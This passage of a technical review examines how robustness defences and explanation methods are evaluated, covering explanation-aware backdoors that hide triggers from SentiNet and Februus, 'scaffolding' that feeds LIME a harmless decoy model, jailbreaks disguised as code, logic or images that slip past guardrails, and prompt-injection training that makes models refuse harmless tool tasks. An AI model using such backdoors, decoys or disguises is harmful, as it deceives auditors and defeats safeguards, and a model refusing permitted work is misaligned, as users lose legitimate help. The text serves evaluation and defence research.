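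Using the same explainer and the same $\tau$ for both systems doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a defence only divided all the model's scores by ten. No label would change, but the squared gradients would shrink a hundredfold, which has the same effect on the weights as multiplying $\tau$ by 100. The explanations would look steadier even though the model had learned nothing new. Since adversarial training tends to shrink gradients, this could affect real comparisons.

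### Models built to mislead

A model's developer can also make an explainer produce misleading results. LIME and some versions of SHAP query the model on artificial inputs with features removed or altered, and those inputs often don't resemble real data. Noppel describes "scaffolding", a method by Slack and colleagues that exploits this difference. The system uses the original model for real inputs but sends LIME's artificial queries to a different, harmless-looking model. A lender could reject applicants because of their age while LIME's explanations listed income as the only factor.

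Attack success would then depend on the hidden model that handles real applications, while explanation consistency would depend on the harmless one. Consistent explanations would therefore give no information about the model that makes the decisions.

A backdoored model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. An explainer often highlights the trigger, and some defences rely on that. SentiNet cuts out the highlighted region, pastes it onto clean images and checks whether it changes how the model classifies them. Februus replaces the region with generated content before the model classifies the image.

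Noppel and colleagues trained backdoored CIFAR-10 networks whose explanations hid the trigger, a 4 × 4 square covering 1.6% of the image. The training loss rewarded both the attacker's label on triggered images and the explanations the original model had given for the same images without the trigger. The attack succeeded on at least 99.8% of images that weren't already in the target class, and accuracy on clean images stayed within about a percentage point of the original 91.9%.

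| Test | Ordinary backdoor | Explanation-aware backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the trigger and SentiNet's highlighted region | 0.706 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy at separating triggered from clean images, using SentiNet's measurements | 99.4% | 61.2% |
| ASR after Februus | 6.3% | 99.9% |

Februus cut the attack success rate from 100% to 6.3% against ordinary backdoors, but it had no effect against the explanation-aware backdoor because it removed the wrong part of the image. An evaluation that used only ordinary backdoors would have missed this failure.

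The disguise was imperfect, since the Grad-CAM maps of triggered images differed from the original model's maps by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.071 for clean images. The attacker also had to control training, so this threat is most relevant to people who use a model someone else trained.

### Training on the consistency score

A developer can undermine the consistency measure by training on it, even without meaning to deceive anyone. Noppel points out that if the loss penalises the distance $d(h(x), h(x'))$ between the clean and attacked explanations, a model could reduce this penalty to zero by producing the same explanation for every input. The explanations would be perfectly consistent but carry no information about the image.

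The Karlsruhe researchers tried to prevent this by also penalising departures from the original model's explanations of clean images. The penalty rules out a single map for every image. But if the original model relied on fragile features, a good defence should change which features the model relies on, and an accurate explanation should then change too. In that case, the penalty discourages the change or encourages maps that no longer match the model.

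Explanation-guided training, which pulls explanation maps towards regions chosen in advance, has a similar problem. Noppel notes that it resembles a deliberate manipulation and asks whether the model really learns to avoid misleading features or the training inadvertently forges the explanations.

### Several explainers and faithfulness tests

One response is to use explainers that work in different ways, since a model tuned to mislead one may not mislead the others. Noppel and colleagues tested this with models built to make explanations show a planted square whenever the trigger was present. They used gradients, Grad-CAM and a propagation method, which passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer. The table shows the average distance between each explanation and the planted square, so a low number means the attacker fooled the explainer.

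| Explainer the attacker trained against | Gradients | Grad-CAM | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.120 | 1.517 | 1.613 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.315 | 0.043 | 0.350 |
| Propagation | 2.310 | 0.581 | 0.057 |
| All three | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

A second explainer usually exposed the deception, although Grad-CAM and propagation partly shared a weakness. But the attacker could fool all three explainers by including them in the training loss. Noppel and colleagues argue that an attacker can't know which explainer the defender will choose and would probably find it impractical to prepare for every possibility. Switching explainers therefore helps only if the defender's choice is hard to guess.

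Adding noise helped less. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an input, weakened the attack slightly, but the attack became effective again once the attacker trained against SmoothGrad.

Sound explainers also disagree, so the evaluator shouldn't require them to produce the same map. Sarpong and Commey cite a mathematical result that no attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes some disagreement unavoidable. It is better to compare each explainer's map for the clean input with its map for the attacked input, then check whether the defence has the same effect on consistency across explainers.

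Faithfulness tests check whether the highlighted features affect the model's output. In a deletion test, the evaluator removes pixels in order of importance and records how fast the model's confidence falls. In an insertion test, the evaluator adds them in the same order and records how fast confidence rises. A constant map should do no better than a random order. Smoothing doesn't guarantee a good result. Myana and colleagues ran insertion tests, where higher scores are better, on the image network ResNet101. SmoothGrad scored 0.18, compared with 0.40 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.49 for their own method.

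The evaluator should run the deletion and insertion tests on both clean and attacked inputs, with and without the defence. If the attribution maps stay the same under attack but the highlighted pixels no longer affect the prediction, the consistency score is misleading. Both tests depend only on how the pixels are ranked by importance, so they miss errors in the size of the attributions. They also create unnatural images, which a system that recognises artificial queries could treat differently.

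### Attacking the label and the explanation together

The strongest check is an attack that tries to produce the misleading outcome directly. Noppel combines two goals in one loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight on the explanation. To disguise an attack, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ rewards a wrong answer and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$ penalises any change in the map.

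The design of the attack strongly affects the result. A simple version pushed the model away from the true class without limit, which overwhelmed the goal of preserving the explanation. After extensive tuning, it left accuracy at 62.8% and changed the explanation maps by 0.028. Steering towards the most likely wrong class instead reduced accuracy to zero and changed the maps by 0.001, as described earlier. An evaluator who used only the simple attack would have concluded that disguised attacks were rare.

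An attacker can also alter both the training data and the images given to the trained model. In another of Noppel's experiments, the attacker copied 1% of the training images, added a trigger to the copies and gave them the target label. At the time of use, the attacker added faint noise to each triggered image to make the explanation look normal again. All the attacks succeeded, and the Grad-CAM maps differed from the clean ones by 0.001, compared with 0.124 when the attacker used only the trigger.

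This disguise depended on access to the exact model. When Noppel tested the same images on separately trained models with the same backdoor, the trigger still worked almost every time, but the difference between the maps rose to 0.107, nearly as large as with no disguise. A changed explanation may therefore still help reveal an attack by someone who can poison the training data but can't inspect the finished model.

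## Which experiments show what a language-model defence responds to?

Developers of a language-model defence often claim that it stops attacks because it recognises malicious intent. Neither a low attack success rate nor consistent explanations establish this. An evaluator can test the claim by removing or replacing the part supposedly responsible for stopping attacks, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the protection disappears.

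An evaluator could replace the malicious instruction in a prompt with a harmless one of similar length and vocabulary. If the defence still rejects the prompt, it was responding to something other than malice. These matched harmless inputs are essential because a system that refuses everything would pass any test that used only attacks.

### Crossing intent with wording

Suppose a filter screens text before a language model processes it, and some texts contain a cue, such as a phrase common in known attacks. The evaluator writes malicious and harmless texts, each with and without the cue, and records how often the filter rejects them:

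| | With the cue | Without the cue | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious text | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
| Harmless text | 70% | 5% | 65 points |
| Effect of malicious intent | 25 points | 35 points | |

This is a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the two factors. The average effect is $(55+65)/2 = 60$ points for the cue and $(25+35)/2 = 30$ points for malicious intent, so the filter responds twice as strongly to the cue as to the intent.

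An ordinary test set could hide this. If every attack in it contained the cue and no harmless text did, the evaluator would see only the 95% and the 5%. The filter would seem excellent, with attack success and false-alarm rates of 5% each. The 90-point difference between those two cells is the sum of the two average effects, which can't be separated using those cells alone. In the other two cells, the filter rejects harmless text with the cue more often than malicious text without it, and an attacker who leaves out the cue succeeds 60% of the time.

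*AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of labelled records of AI agents at work, shows how much the mix of cues can vary. Suspicious keywords appeared in 71.0% of hijacked runs and 23.9% of ordinary harmless runs, but in 97.3% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. With these proportions, the example filter would miss 21% of attacks. It would reject 21% of ordinary harmless texts and 68% of the hard ones.

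A sound defence would reject most malicious texts and few harmless ones, whether or not they contain the cue. With rejection rates of 95% and 93% for malicious text and 6% and 5% for harmless text, the average effect of intent would be 88.5 points and that of the cue 1.5. A sound defence can still respond slightly to the cue, because a phrase common in attacks is some evidence of an attack when the text is ambiguous. With 100 independent texts per cell, sampling error gives each average effect in the first table a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 points.

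### Who refused the request?

When a language model has a guardrail in front of it, either the guardrail can block the input or the model can decline to answer because of its training. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They put WildGuard, a text classifier, in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, two models that accept text and images, and sent 100 HarmBench requests in each condition.

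When WildGuard flags an input, the system returns a fixed refusal sentence without querying the model. The researchers could therefore count WildGuard's blocks by searching for that sentence, and they used a language-model judge to count the model's refusals among the remaining responses. They then changed what WildGuard received. In two of the three conditions, the attacker had disguised the request as a code-completion task or a formal logic problem.

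| What WildGuard received | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share of refusals | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the plain request in an image | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% | 7% (InternVL3), 59% (Pixtral) |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 25–48% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 1% |

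The last condition can't happen in deployment, because WildGuard would have to read text that the attacker had hidden. But an evaluator can create it by accident, because some test datasets store the original request next to the disguised one. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark and found that several made this mistake easy. Apart from their own measurements, they found no published results inflated by the mistake.

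WildGuard's refusal rate can overstate how much harm it prevents. With the code disguise, it blocked 28 of the requests sent to InternVL3, but the attack success rate fell by only 9 points, from 57% to 48%. Because WildGuard passes on everything else unchanged, roughly 19 of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. Across both models and disguises, adding WildGuard lowered the attack success rate by 9 to 20 points when it received the disguised request and by 38 to 59 points when it received the original.

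Two text-only guardrails were tested on 100 harmful requests sent as plain text. WildGuard blocked all 100, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. Neither blocked any of them when the same words were in an image. They also blocked none of 200 matched harmless requests in images. The image results were the same for harmful and harmless requests because the test program removes the image before calling a text-only guardrail.

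The total number of refusals barely shows this on InternVL3. In the image condition, the system refused 91 requests with WildGuard and 100 with GuardReasoner-VL, a guardrail that also processes images. WildGuard itself produced none of the 91 refusals, while GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100. The difference was obvious on Pixtral because it answers harmful requests more readily. Its attack success rate in the image condition was 60% without a guardrail, 59% with WildGuard and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

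### A placebo image and a replaced slot

Zhang and colleagues also examined ECSO (Eyes Closed, Safety On), a defence that runs only when the input includes an image. The model first answers normally, and ECSO then prompts it to check whether its answer is harmful. If the model classifies the answer as harmful, ECSO prompts it to describe the image in relation to the request, then answer again from the description alone. The prompt templates for the harm check, the description and the final answer each have a slot for the user's request.

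In the placebo test, the researchers attached an image unrelated to the request. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the code disguise, 68% of attacks succeeded under ECSO without an image, compared with 5% when the image showed a caption about mountain scenery and 8% when it was blank white. Without a defence, the scenery caption changed attack success rates by only −9 to +4 points across the models tested. The image contained nothing harmful for ECSO to detect, so its only role was to switch on the extra steps.

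However, those steps had received the original request. When the researchers gave them the disguised request instead, the 63-point benefit shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. They made the same comparison on seven combinations of model and disguise, and ECSO's benefit shrank by 18 to 60 points on six of them. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the formal-logic disguise, where ECSO lowered the attack success rate by 27 points with the disguised request and 24 with the original.

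To find which step mattered, Zhang and colleagues put the original request into one slot at a time on InternVL3 and Pixtral. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Model and disguise | Disguised request in all slots | Original in harm check only | Original in description only | Original in final answer only | Original in all slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, code | 48% | 45% | 43% | 30% | 12% |
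| Pixtral, code | 52% | 49% | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| InternVL3, logic | 43% | 46% | 48% | 49% | 26% |
| Pixtral, logic | 47% | 51% | 47% | 44% | 35% |

The researchers had predicted that the harm check would matter most, but replacing its text made no significant difference. With the code disguise, most of the benefit came from giving the model the original request when it wrote its final answer. The model could refuse this undisguised request more easily, but ECSO hadn't become better at detecting attacks.

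The formal-logic results fit this account less well. On InternVL3, no single replacement lowered the attack success rate, but replacing all three lowered it by 17 points. The slots may matter only in combination there, and replacing them in pairs would test this.

They ran the same test on SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases a prompt several times, answers each version and chooses a response by vote. Giving the voting step the original request changed 96 of InternVL3's 100 responses and all of Pixtral's, so the replacement clearly took effect, but attack success rates moved by at most 3 points. SemanticSmooth's protection therefore didn't depend on reading the hidden request. The defence cut InternVL3's attack success rate from 57% to 2% when requests were disguised as code, but it helped much less when they were disguised as formal logic.

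These experiments used 100 prompts per condition, and the slot replacements covered only two fairly small models. Four judges agreed on the direction of ECSO's effect on the code disguise, but the attack success rates based on their judgements differed by a factor of two to four. A second round of data collection confirmed that giving a defence the original request inflated the results most for WildGuard, less for ECSO and not at all for SemanticSmooth.

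*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) also found that outcomes often depended more on the model than on the defence. It tested fluently worded jailbreaks against six defences that alter or check prompts. None of the single-turn defences gave consistent protection, and the ranking of the models by attack success rate was nearly the same whichever defence was used. With no defence, four models refused every attack, but adding a defence made at least one of them answer some attacks, though never more than 11%.

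One of the six, Self-Denoised Smoothing, masks parts of a prompt and has a model fill the gaps. *Breaking the Assumptions* predicted that a model told to complete the text faithfully would rebuild the attack. An evaluator could test this prediction directly by comparing the completed prompt with the original attack.

### Position, trigger words and topic

Some defences against prompt injection retrain the language model. StruQ trains it on prompts in which special markers separate the user's instructions from outside data, to teach it to ignore instructions in the data. SecAlign trains it on pairs of better and worse responses to such prompts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that models trained in these ways learn shortcuts, meaning superficial patterns that separate attacks from harmless prompts in the training data but are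 weak evidence of intent.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with no defence, with StruQ and with SecAlign, as well as five external guardrails. All the diagnostic inputs were harmless, so the experiments cover only the bottom row of the factorial table.

To test position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. The table shows how often the models gave no usable answer to questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects:

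| Model | Defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama figures are poor evidence of a shortcut. The Llama prompts put the second question in a separate section labelled "input", which these defences reserve for untrusted data. A model trained to ignore instructions in that section works as intended if it leaves the question unanswered.

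Both questions are in the same section of the Mistral prompts, so the Mistral figures are more convincing. But Li and colleagues count any response without an identifiable answer as a refusal, so some models may have stopped after the first question. They also describe the undefended figures as coming from prompts with a single question, so the comparison mixes the effect of the defence with that of a longer prompt.

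A further test avoids that last problem. The researchers gave five questions at once to undefended Mistral and to Mistral with StruQ. The undefended model kept answering throughout, but the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards. This is good evidence that StruQ training made Mistral worse at answering later questions, but not that the model had learned to treat later text as suspicious.

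For trigger words, Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks. They report that a single trigger word raises rejection by 40 to 50 points, but gaps that large appear for only two of the external guardrails. Those gaps also compare different prompts. A better comparison is with the same prompts after the researchers removed the trigger words:

| Guardrail | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts without them |
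|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the words lowered ProtectAIv2's rejection rate by 30 points, which is strong evidence that it responds to them. For LakeraGuard, the words account for only about 11 points of the 49-point gap between the first two columns, so something else about the prompts caused most of it. Deepset hardly responded to the words, since it rejected nearly all of these prompts with or without them.

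Deleting words also changes a prompt's length and grammar. The researchers say that a control, which inserts neutral technical terms instead, had no comparable effect, but they give no figures for it.

The effect on the retrained models was small and inconsistent. Li and colleagues asked them whether each of the 113 prompts was a prompt injection. Undefended Llama 3 wrongly flagged 8 prompts, compared with 14 after StruQ training and 18 after SecAlign training. Undefended Mistral wrongly flagged 3, compared with 17 after StruQ training and none after SecAlign training.

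The evidence that defences respond to topic is the weakest. Li and colleagues report lower accuracy on exam questions after defence training and attribute it to unfamiliar subjects, but they didn't compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones. Five of the six average accuracies also match the averages from the two-question experiment, apart from rounding, so the drop seems to be mostly the same effect of question position. Much of the loss disappears when the question comes first. Llama 3 with StruQ answered 60% of MMLU questions correctly when they came first and 5% when they came second, compared with 68% and 62% for the undefended model.

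### Failures before any attack could appear

In an agent, a language model chooses an action, such as opening a file, and receives the result before choosing the next one. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested defended models on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers office work, banking, travel and messaging. They recorded whether the first action was valid and whether the agent finished the task within ten steps.

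| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Li and Zhao measured first-step failure rates of 47% to 77% for StruQ and SecAlign, against 3% without a defence. Most of StruQ's failures were malformed actions, whereas SecAlign's were refusals to use the tools. At the first step, the model has received only its instructions and the task, so the attack-like phrases that the researchers inserted into some later tool results couldn't have caused these failures.

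The first-step failures also aren't direct evidence of shortcut learning, because the researchers didn't vary a cue at that step. The result shows that the models were damaged, but not why. They may have lost some of their ability to write tool commands. A useful control would be to retrain the same models for as long on similar data without attacks. If they failed just as often, the damage wouldn't be specific to defence training.

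SecAlign's refusals may also come from Li and Zhao's training examples. In one, a user asks for the contents of a file that contains a malicious instruction. The preferred response declines to follow the malicious instruction, but it doesn't list the contents either. Training on many such examples could teach a model to refuse file tasks in general. A preferred response that completed the task and ignored the malicious instruction might avoid this.

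First-step failures also don't predict how many tasks an agent will complete. Llama 3 with StruQ failed at the first step more often than Mistral with SecAlign, but completed 80% of the tasks, compared with 1% for the Mistral agent. The StruQ agent made a valid first action on only 22 tasks but finished 40 within two steps, so at least 18 tasks succeeded after an invalid first action and at most one more action. Either those tasks needed almost no work, or the researchers' program misclassified some actions or results. Li and Zhao checked that StruQ's formatting markers weren't the main cause of the malformed actions.

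Meta SecAlign, a version released by Meta, had a completion rate within a percentage point of undefended Llama 3's. The comparison is imperfect because Meta SecAlign is based on the newer Llama 3.1, but it shows that defence training doesn't always damage agents badly.

Li and Zhao also report that defence training made Llama 3 worse at detecting attacks. On 289 malicious prompts, the detection rate fell from 82.7% to 37.4% with StruQ and to 26.7% with SecAlign. But they chose 160 of those prompts because undefended models refused them and defended models didn't, and the other 129 because the prompts got past several defences. This selection almost guaranteed a large drop. They acknowledge that the set shows kinds of failure, not overall performance.

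Comparing their harmless prompts is more informative. All 61 contained trigger words, and 31 were about computer security. Llama 3 with StruQ refused about 70% of both the security prompts and the general ones. With SecAlign, it refused 14 of the 31 security prompts but only 1 of the 30 general ones, and SecAlign's results on Mistral were similar. SecAlign therefore seems to have reacted to security topics, or to their combination with trigger words, even when the request was harmless. Testing security prompts without trigger words would distinguish between these two explanations.

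### Has any defence passed a factorial test?

None of these experiments shows a defence passing a full test with new attacks and difficult harmless inputs. GuardReasoner-VL comes close for one factor, whether the request arrives as text or as an image. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it blocked these shares of requests:

| Type of request | Sent as text | Sent as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99% | 99% |
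| Ordinary harmless | 14% | 11% |
| Harmless but difficult | 76% | 81% |

With ordinary harmless requests, the average effect is 86.5 points for harmful intent and 1.5 for format. The effect of intent drops to 20.5 points with the difficult requests, which come from a benchmark of harmless prompts chosen because they tend to trigger refusals. GuardReasoner-VL is therefore barely affected by format, but it often mistakes harmless requests that look harmful for harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 can't process images, but it did much better on the difficult requests when they were text, blocking only 10% of them compared with 81% of harmful requests.

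A developer can also build the matched comparison into the training data. For each category of harmful prompts, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) adds harmless counterparts that keep the topic and, where possible, the alarming words, but change the intent. A classifier can't separate such pairs by looking for alarming words. But the pairs cover only the two cells of the factorial table with alarming words, so an evaluator would also need malicious prompts that avoid them.

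*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes a guardrail tested on harmful and harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, each with direct or adversarial wording. The guardrail uses Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations to sort prompts into these four groups, and it classified 94% of the test prompts correctly. It scored 0.98 at separating harmful from harmless prompts, where guessing scores 0.5.

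This is the most encouraging result of the group, but the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, which may contain cues that reveal the label. In *AgentDrift*'s banking tasks, a simple lookup got 96.9% of test cases right from such cues alone. It predicted whether an attack had succeeded by copying the most common training label for the same simulated environment, without using any information about what the agent did. A stronger test of the WildJailbreak guardrail would use prompts from another source, report the rejection rate in each cell and include attacks designed against the guardrail.

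## What do internal representations show about robustness training?

The WildJailbreak guardrail used a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute between input and output, to classify prompts. Researchers can also compare activations before and after robustness training. Activations can show what the model computed from the parts of an input that input attributions identify as influencing the output. For example, *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, cites work in which a signal for "harmful" stayed active inside models even when a jailbreak had stopped them from refusing.

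A change in activations may have no effect on robustness. Suppose a network computes the linear score $2a + b$ by adding two hidden units, $h_1 = 2a$ and $h_2 = b$. Training could multiply both units by ten and have the last layer divide their sum by ten. The activations would change, but the score for every input would stay the same, so the same attacks would succeed. A measured difference in activations counts as a cause of robustness only if deliberately adding or removing it changes how well the model resists attacks.

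### Fragile features and model-specific flaws

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers are vulnerable partly because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, they define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

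$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered training photographs very slightly, so that a standard classifier assigned each one to a wrong class. They then relabelled each photograph with that wrong class and trained a new classifier on them. The training set looked mislabelled to a person, yet the new classifier did well on ordinary photographs, so the tiny alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

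A later replication on CIFAR-10 reached 62% accuracy with randomly chosen wrong classes, compared with 10% for guessing. However, some of that information may be robust. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that faint robust cues could explain at least 23.5% accuracy out of a total of 88%.

Other attacks carry almost no such information. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack to fool one network without fooling ten others trained from different random starting points. It succeeded 98.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 0.8% of its images fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for PGD. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features.

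### Sorting attacks by mechanism

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turn this distinction into a measurement. They use "adversarial bugs" for attacked samples that exploit flaws specific to one network. Their method compares the outputs of several networks and doesn't examine activations:

1. Train the network under test, then four more with the same procedure but different random starting points.
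2. Attack the first network and keep the attacked images that changed its label.
3. Average the other four networks' class probabilities, once for the clean image and once for the attacked one.
4. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they diverge.
5. Divide by the average distance between clean images from the two classes involved.

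In symbols, with $\tilde f$ for the averaged networks and $\rho$ for the average distance in the last step,

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{clean}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}.$$

Suppose the four networks give a clean photograph a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, and the distance between ordinary cat and dog photographs is typically 0.70. If the attacked version gets 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.10 and the score is 0.14. The other networks' predictions hardly changed, so the attack mostly exploited a flaw in the network it targeted. If the attacked version gets 10% and 90%, the score is 0.87, which suggests that the attack changed features all the networks use.

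The table gives Crawford and colleagues' results for ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10. A dash means that they report no figure.

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Standard training: accuracy under attack | Standard training: successes scoring below 0.1 | Adversarial training: accuracy under attack | Adversarial training: successes scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
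| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

In both networks, small attacks often exploit bugs and large ones mostly exploit shared features, but after adversarial training the shift happens at a larger attack size. The training also raised the average change needed to disturb the shared features from about 3 to 13 out of 255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives a network more robust features and protects it against bugs.

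The evidence that adversarial training protects against bugs is good only for small attacks. With a budget of 3, bugs account for more than a third of all images in the standard network, while the attack lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 4.6 points in total. With a budget of 8, bugs are more common in the adversarially trained network, where they account for roughly a tenth of all images, compared with about 0.2% in the standard network.

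Despite that reversal, standard networks still have bugs at this budget, where Nakkiran's attack found one for nearly every image. PGD tends to find shared features first once the budget is large enough, so the percentages describe only what one attack found. Running Nakkiran's attack against both networks would better test which has more bugs.

The method can also show that two defences lower attack success in different ways. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low when someone perturbs its weights instead of its inputs. Against attacks with a budget of 1, SAM raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the change needed to disturb the shared features stayed at about 3 out of 255, so SAM seems to have removed bugs without making the features more robust.

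The classification assumes that a flaw shared by all five networks is a feature of the data, but it could also come from their common architecture or training procedure. A separate check by Crawford and colleagues does support the distinction. When they applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to attacked images, ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, whereas about 86% of the bug images returned to the correct label.

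### Setting superposition in small models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for a cause inside the network. Superposition means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which forces some features to share directions. If $v_j$ is the direction for feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how active the feature is, the network reads feature $j$ from the activations $h$ as

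$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. If 30 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the reading of feature $j$ without changing feature $j$ itself. If the directions were at right angles, the same changes would add nothing.

Gorton and Lewis tested this with toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied superposition by changing how often the features occur, because a network can pack rare features together with little interference. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped when pairs of features pointed in opposite directions along one dimension. Making features rarer also changes the data, so this experiment doesn't vary superposition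 alone.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, changed the width of the hidden layer instead. Their toy networks had to identify which of several groups of numbers had the largest total, so the researchers could recalculate the right answer after each attack. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When it was narrower, the attacks closely followed the directions the researchers had calculated from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, but other causes may exist.

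Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse, whether robustness affects superposition, by training their toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. Both vulnerability and superposition fell, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in a standard network as in a robust one. They describe this as robustness controlling superposition, but they intervened on the training, which could have changed robustness and superposition separately. Some of the trained networks were also more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition can't be the whole explanation. The attack took only one gradient step, and the gain in robustness might be smaller with a stronger attack.

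### Observing superposition in ResNet18

The evidence from full-sized networks is weaker because Gorton and Lewis could not set superposition in them. They used ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against attacks of four sizes, including zero. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few learned features. For the same number of active features, the more robust networks' activations were easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition.

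They say they can't think of another explanation, but adversarial training may make activations vary in fewer directions, which could make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap. Attacked images also activated more features than clean ones (351 versus 126 in the last stage under PGD). This fits the idea that attacks exploit interference, but any unusual input might have a similar effect. Testing random noise of the same size would show whether it does.

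Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted features instead of measuring reconstruction error. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation and the layer has $N$ neurons, their measure is

$$\psi = \frac{F}{N}, \qquad F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}.$$

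If 20 features contribute equally in a layer with 10 neurons, $F = 20$ and $\psi = 2$.

In small networks, adversarial training as much as doubled the feature count on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it doesn't.

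This might reconcile the two sets of results, since ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10 and leaves less spare capacity. But the two groups used different measures, which could also explain the disagreement. Either way, a fall in superposition isn't a reliable sign of robustness.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled the width of a layer in larger image classifiers, but they mainly tested whether interference predicts the form of an attack. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 in the narrowest CIFAR-10 network and 0.16 when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. This is evidence that attacks exploit interference when there is a lot of it, but not that adversarial training works by reducing it.

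### How latent adversarial training changed refusal

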